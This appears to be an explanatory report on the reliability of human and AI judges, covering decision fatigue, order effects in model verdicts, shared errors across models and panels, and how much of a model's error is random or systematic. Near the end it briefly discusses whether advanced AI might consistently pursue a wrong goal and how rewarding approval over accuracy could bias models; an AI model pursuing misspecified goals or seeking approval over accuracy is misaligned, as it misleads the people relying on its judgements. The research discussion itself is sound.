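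That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculation assumed that fatigue could shift ratings by ten points or more, although the urgency scale is only four points long. A small effect is closer to zero than to ten points, so it could count as evidence against fatigue. If the calculation had instead assumed effects of about 0.28 points, the size the study was designed to detect, the end-of-shift result for urgency would have favoured fatigue by about 1.4 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way. The intervals in the table are more informative. They rule out a rise of 0.28 points, but not one of 0.1.

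The study also shows a pattern that researchers could easily mistake for an effect of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 am, 19.3% at around 6 pm and 21.1% at around midnight. But people who call at midnight may be sicker than those who call in the morning, and local clinics are closed then.

Andersson and colleagues did not measure how tired the nurses felt or check whether their ratings were medically correct. They inferred breaks from gaps between calls, some of which the nurses may have spent on paperwork. The nurses used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which might have kept their decisions steady.

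Other healthcare studies have reported fatigue effects. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), which covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline, closely parallels the Swedish study.

Andersson and colleagues list the Scottish study among those in which ratings became more urgent as the time since the last break increased. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 publications and found significant effects in 45% of tests for fatigue. If fatigue had no effect, about 5% would be significant by chance. However, the share could also be higher because researchers can choose among many signs of fatigue, journals prefer positive results, and patients seen late in the day may differ from those seen early. The review also found that studies defined fatigue inconsistently, and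 the 45% figure doesn't show how large the effects are.

### Separate calls and shared conversations

A language model's weights do not change while it scores essays. As Song (2026) notes in *Cross-Context Review*, a new session has no memory of earlier ones. The thousandth essay is therefore treated the same as the first, apart from the variation between identical calls. This assumes that the operator keeps the same model version and uses no memory feature.

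If the operator sends the essays one after another in the same conversation, the input is different for each essay:

separate calls: p(score | marking guide, essay)

one conversation: p(score | marking guide, earlier essays and their scores, essay)

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether this affects verdicts, using 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small open models. Each judged 21 items in each of three areas, answering "yes" or "no". They saw every item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each version ran ten times. These are the shares of comparisons in which the most common answer changed once there was a history:

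| Question | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Is this code production-ready? | 29% |
| Is this comment appropriate? | 11% |
| Is this meal a healthy choice? | 6% |
| All three | 15% |

Run-to-run noise can't explain most of these changes, because in about 88% of the comparisons Temkit could classify, the model had given the same answer every time when asked without a history. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where the model was undecided as on items where it was certain.

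The average shift was about five percentage points, which Temkit describes as a shift towards "no". But the paper's formula gives a different direction. It measures the change in the probability of a target answer, which is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two. A negative score after a mostly "no" history should therefore mean fewer "no" answers:

| Earlier answers | Score | Temkit's reading | The formula as printed |
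|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | 11 points more "no" | 11 points less "no" |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | 10 points more "no" | 10 points less "no" |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | 5 points less "no" | 5 points less "no" |

In Temkit's interpretation, models tend to repeat their recent verdicts. But if the formula is right, any history of verdicts makes "yes" more likely, and a run of rejections has the largest effect, perhaps because an item looks better after a series of bad ones.

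A follow-up test fits the formula better. On the code questions, the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B would begin their answer with "yes" rose from 13% and 14% after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. The test covered only two small models, and a reply's first word is not always its verdict. The evidence that history changes verdicts is therefore stronger than the evidence about the direction of the change, which an operator would need to know to correct for it.

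No people took part, and Temkit acknowledges that the drift might be larger or smaller than a human reviewer's. Newer versions of the models have also come out since the experiment.

### Long inputs and "cognitive fatigue"

Earlier cases can also affect a judgement by making the input longer. Before writing each token, a model assigns weights to the tokens already in its input, and each set of weights adds up to 1. If every token had equal weight, a 100-token instruction would have half the total weight next to a 100-token essay, but only 1% next to 9,900 tokens of essays. Trained models give relevant text much more than an equal share, but a long input still contains more text that can draw weight away from the instruction.

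Song cites a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues in which the performance of 18 models fell as inputs grew longer. Temkit cites an experiment with GPT, Claude and Gemini models in which accuracy was up to 73% lower when items followed other material than when they appeared alone. The typical drop was smaller, and neither result covers the newest models.

Song's own experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 found a less clear disadvantage. The model looked for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a fresh one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that chance could explain. A second review in the original conversation scored lower, at 21.7%. Song had first reported a clear advantage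 for fresh conversations over a single review in the original one, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records and averaging the others.

Some researchers use the word fatigue for models too. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose an index of how far a model has deteriorated while writing a long text:

index = 0.40 × loss of attention to the prompt + 0.35 × abnormal uncertainty about the next token + 0.25 × drift in the model's internal state

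Each part of the index runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers chose the weights in advance. In nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the index correlated at 0.94 with repetitive text and predicted falling performance. Longer inputs made the deterioration start earlier. With an input of 1,446 tokens, roughly two pages, attention to the prompt was close to zero throughout.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the index measures decline within a single long answer. A judge that replies with only a score writes too little for this kind of decline to develop. Unlike a tired person, a model doesn't need rest to recover, because starting a new conversation removes the accumulated text.

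### Tiredness, comparison and crowding

Three explanations for changes during a long batch make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the change should depend on | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Work done since the last rest | A break |
| Comparison with earlier cases | What those cases and verdicts were | Hiding them |
| Crowding | The amount of text in the input | A shorter input |

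Temkit's results mostly fit the comparison explanation. Five earlier judgements had about as much effect as 50, whereas the effect of crowding should have grown as the conversation got longer. Replacing 50 evenly split judgements with 50 trivia questions and answers also reduced the size of the shift on the code questions, from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Crowding may still have had some effect on Llama, whose probability of starting its answer with "yes" rose further between five and 50 judgements.

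People also seem to be influenced by the previous case. In the parole data, Meier and colleagues found that judges were more likely to approve a request after approving the one before. They also cite a study in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to applicants they saw earlier in the day, the opposite of what the fatigue theory predicts. These studies compared different people's cases at different times of day. Temkit could give models the same item with and without a history, which makes it easier to rule out differences between the cases. A matched comparison would give people the same sequences.

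### The cost of judging cases separately

The simplest way to prevent order effects is to send each case in its own call. This costs more because each call repeats the instructions. With a 1,000-token marking guide and 100 essays of 800 tokens each, separate calls use 180,000 input tokens, compared with 81,000 if all the essays go into one prompt.

When separate calls are too expensive, Temkit recommends mixing good and bad items instead of sorting them. The evidence for this is weak. Three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, and "no" answers increased steadily when the items ran from good to bad, as they should when later items are worse. The average shift from the verdicts the models gave in separate calls was small and not significant in the sorted list (d = −0.07), and clearly larger in the mixed one (d = −0.46).

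A judge that sees only one case also loses useful information. It can't tell whether an essay belongs in the top fifth of the class, or notice that two students handed in the same text. Seeing several people's work together can produce a wider spread of ratings, as it did in the experiments on rating staff. If 45 of the last 50 insurance claims from one source were fraudulent, a borderline claim from that source deserves more suspicion than it would alone.

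An operator can supply some of this information without showing the model the whole batch. The prompt can state the average or the usual rate of fraud, as the prompt in one of the staff-rating experiments gave the average worker's score. To rank essays, the model can compare them two at a time in separate calls, but comparing every pair among 100 essays in both orders takes 9,900 calls.

A cheaper option is to include the same few marked examples in every call. They may still make the judge too harsh or too lenient, but they are the same for every student, so a student's score no longer depends on whose essay came before.

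## Errors that different models share

Judging each case in a separate call stops earlier cases from affecting later ones, but a mistake built into the model still affects every case it judges. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will refuse about 125 in every million sound applicants (0.05³). If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, all three will refuse the same 50,000. Each lender's error rate is 5% either way, so no lender could detect the difference by checking its own decisions.

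Using different models helps only if those models make different mistakes.

### The effective number of judges

Statisticians have long known that several sources with related errors contain only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985) put it in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose the errors of N judges each have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of their average judgement then has variance

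σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

The average of M independent judges would have an error variance of σ² ÷ M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives

effective number of judges = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.68 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent judges. A thousand such judges would be equivalent to about 1.5, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would help far more than adding judges, since ten judges would then be equivalent to 3.6 independent ones.

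The formula is based on a correlation, so it does not capture any error that is the same in every case, such as judging everything too harshly by the same amount. It is also only approximate for majority votes, because it describes averages.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards:

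| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a basic design added another 8 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with this information. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On Helm, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement was about 13 points higher. Unexpectedly, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

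A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, the judge will mark 72 of the weaker model's answers as correct instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer is different.

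Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms rank the same applicants and each interviews its top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% got no interview. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if every firm ranked applicants perfectly for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter and 75% would get no interview. In a related simulation, each firm could hire one person. Firms made the best hires with the newest models, although those models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, so greater accuracy can be worth some loss of diversity.

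### Forecasts of real events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. A forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

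The events were decided between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Without these, the average correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers don't seem to be the main cause of the correlation, though this check would miss questions whose outcome only one or two models had seen.

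A more serious problem is that every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people who know nothing about them guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both will usually be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate at 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86 even though their guesses are unrelated. The models' correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that they reason alike. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

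Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation between models' errors with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the range for people comes from an earlier study. People's errors on these 568 questions might correlate much more strongly, because everyone's error on a question would be measured against the same outcome.

### Do people pick up the models' errors?

If many people consult similar models, the models' errors could also become correlated errors among people. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The test compared the crowd's forecast just before that month with its forecast in February 2023 or later:

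change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The term with b accounts for people learning more about the event over time. The term with c measures any further movement towards the models. The estimate of c was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to +0.073). If the models' forecast was 40 points above the crowd's, this predicts a rise of 0.9 points (95% interval −1.1 to +2.9).

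The result provides little evidence either way. With 179 questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their forecasts were much more accurate than the models'. The models used, such as GPT-4o, did not exist in early 2023, so nobody could have copied their forecasts then. Experiments in which people read a chatbot's reply provide better evidence that models can influence judgement. For example, an approving reply made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel.

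Models may also have learned some errors from people's writing. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" most on roughly the same topics as the models did later (correlation 0.87). But the correlation covers only five topics, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.053). If models did learn this bias from people, someone who asks a model for a second opinion might get an answer that shares their own bias.

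### Adding runs or models

The easiest way to form a panel is to run one model several times. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by having copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to 50 questions at a time. Each copy started with $100, and the market price represented the group's combined belief. Ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy outside the market, a difference that chance could explain. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference to accuracy, which stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%.

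The copies' errors correlated at 0.70. This may be partly because each copy saw the market price before betting, since separate runs of the same model correlated at 0.59. Across four small models, separate runs of one model correlated at 0.68 on average, the figure used in the worked example above. Runs of different models correlated at 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

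Extra copies of one model add little because, as with repeated scoring, they can remove only occasion noise.

Begin and colleagues also found that training on preferences makes copies of a model more alike. In the openly published Tulu 3 models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger version's accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the training may still be worthwhile. Telling the copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear change in accuracy.

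Models from different companies still tend to make errors on the same items, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best model requires the correct answers.

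Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they seem. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same collections of items and found them worth 2.0 to 2.2 judges by the same formula. The 32 models' votes matched the way the 100 people had divided on each item about as well as the votes of 2.3 to 3.8 people picked at random. Li, Yu and Li project that another 32 models would add only about 0.1 of a person.

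The choice of models for a panel matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. These replacements removed some of the six most accurate models, whose errors overlapped, and added models ranked 15th or lower. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new ones.

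Panels sometimes beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, used 21 judges that were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed each judge alone. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a system that picked judges for each case beat both fixed panels and the best single judge.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that none of its panels reliably beat the best single judge. On 83 items that an automated judge called Jev had confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models repeated the error 82 times. When all four judges disagree with the official answer, though, the official answer may sometimes be wrong.

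### Hard questions and tempting mistakes

A high rate of agreement may not mean that models are unusually alike, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues compared the agreement between models with the rate expected if they chose wrong answers at random. Suppose 70% of those who get a question wrong choose one particular wrong option, and 15% choose each of the other two. Two people who err independently would then agree 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), not the 33% expected from random choice. Compared with 53.5%, the 60% agreement on Helm would not be remarkable.

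Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg is an author of both studies. They used a formula from educational testing, in which

chance of a correct response = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here Φ converts the number in brackets to a probability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how strongly the response depends on ability. The researchers treated each answer option as an item, to account for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. They then measured how much more the models agreed than the formula predicted. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

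The formula can miss errors that all the models in the data share, as Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows. When they applied it only to OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, those models no longer seemed to make similar errors. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model has the same weakness, it attributes the shared errors to the difficulty of the questions.

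To measure difficulty independently of the models, Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people, then predicted how accurate the panel would have been if difficulty were the only reason its errors coincided. On the main set of items, the panel fell 22 points short of this prediction. When the items were divided more finely, into ten levels of difficulty, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall on the three sets remained unexplained. This suggests that difficulty explains only part of the shared error, although human disagreement may be an imperfect measure because questions that people find easy can be hard for models.

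The cause of shared errors doesn't change how accurate a panel's verdict is, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. Ten judges that all fail on hard questions are of little use, even if difficulty is the only reason they fail together. If the questions are hard for everyone, replacing some of the models with people won't help much, but people might catch mistakes that come from the models' training.

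### Are people's errors less alike?

None of these studies measured how strongly individual people's errors correlate and compared that with the correlation between models' errors on the same questions. Kohli comes closest, with estimates of what a panel of ten people would be worth on the same items. But the study simulated the panel by drawing ten answers for each item from the pool of 100, without following any one person from item to item.

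Treating the majority view of the 100 people as the correct answer also favours the people. A mistake that most of them made counted as correct, so models that avoided it were marked wrong. The comparison between 32 models and about three people has the same bias.

Professional economists show how similar people's errors can be. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a survey of US forecasters from 1968 to 2023, with an average of 38 participants each time. They estimated error correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. These figures allow a rough comparison, using the formula for the effective number of judges:

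| Judges | Task | Error correlation | What ten would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Simulated people (Kohli) | The same items | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |
| Different models (Spiro) | World events | 0.74–0.82 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Economists (Diebold and colleagues) | Economic growth | 0.80–0.84 | 1.2 |
| Economists (Diebold and colleagues) | Inflation | 0.58–0.65 | 1.5–1.6 |

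The correlation between judges' errors depends at least as much on the task as on whether the judges are people or models. Nearly every economist missed the start of the pandemic recession because nobody could have known it was coming. Neither the economists' errors nor those of the simulated people therefore show how the correlation among people's errors compares with that among models'.

### Random and systematic failures

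More accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, which might suggest that as models improve, their remaining errors become systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related question by asking how much of one model's error changes from run to run. They generally ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias² and variance, as in the formula for bias and noise. Their main measure was

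incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors are entirely random. For multiple-choice questions, the study measured distances between probability distributions instead of squared differences, though both gave similar results.

A model's incoherence can rise without the model becoming more erratic. If an old model has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 1, its incoherence is 10%. If its successor has a bias² of 2 and the same variance, its incoherence is 33%, although its total error has fallen from 10 to 3.

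The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now well behind the leading models. They answered questions on science, general knowledge and AI safety, and tried to fix software bugs. The researchers recorded which automated tests each attempted fix passed. For safety questions with no fixed answer, they measured only how much the responses varied.

Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or, on software tasks, took more steps. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling with a question, rather than the cause of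 its erratic answers.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so randomness made up a growing share of the error.

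These results are evidence against the idea that better models will always fail systematically. They don't contradict the finding that accurate models share mistakes, because that finding came from single answers to multiple-choice questions, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts by one model. A model could have persistent misconceptions about some questions and still give inconsistent answers to others that need long reasoning.

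Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear right answers, where they think the training goal was close to the intended one. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Rewarding approval instead of accuracy would be an example. Bias can also dominate in work unlike their hard reasoning tasks, such as essay scoring, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's harshness was much larger than the usual variation between runs.

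Averaging works well when errors are random. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, and the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder when a model takes actions, because it usually can't undo a payment or a deleted file and try again. An operator who only needs verdicts can run the model several times on a sample of cases with known answers. More runs will help if the wrong verdicts change from run to run. If they stay the same, the operator needs a different judge.
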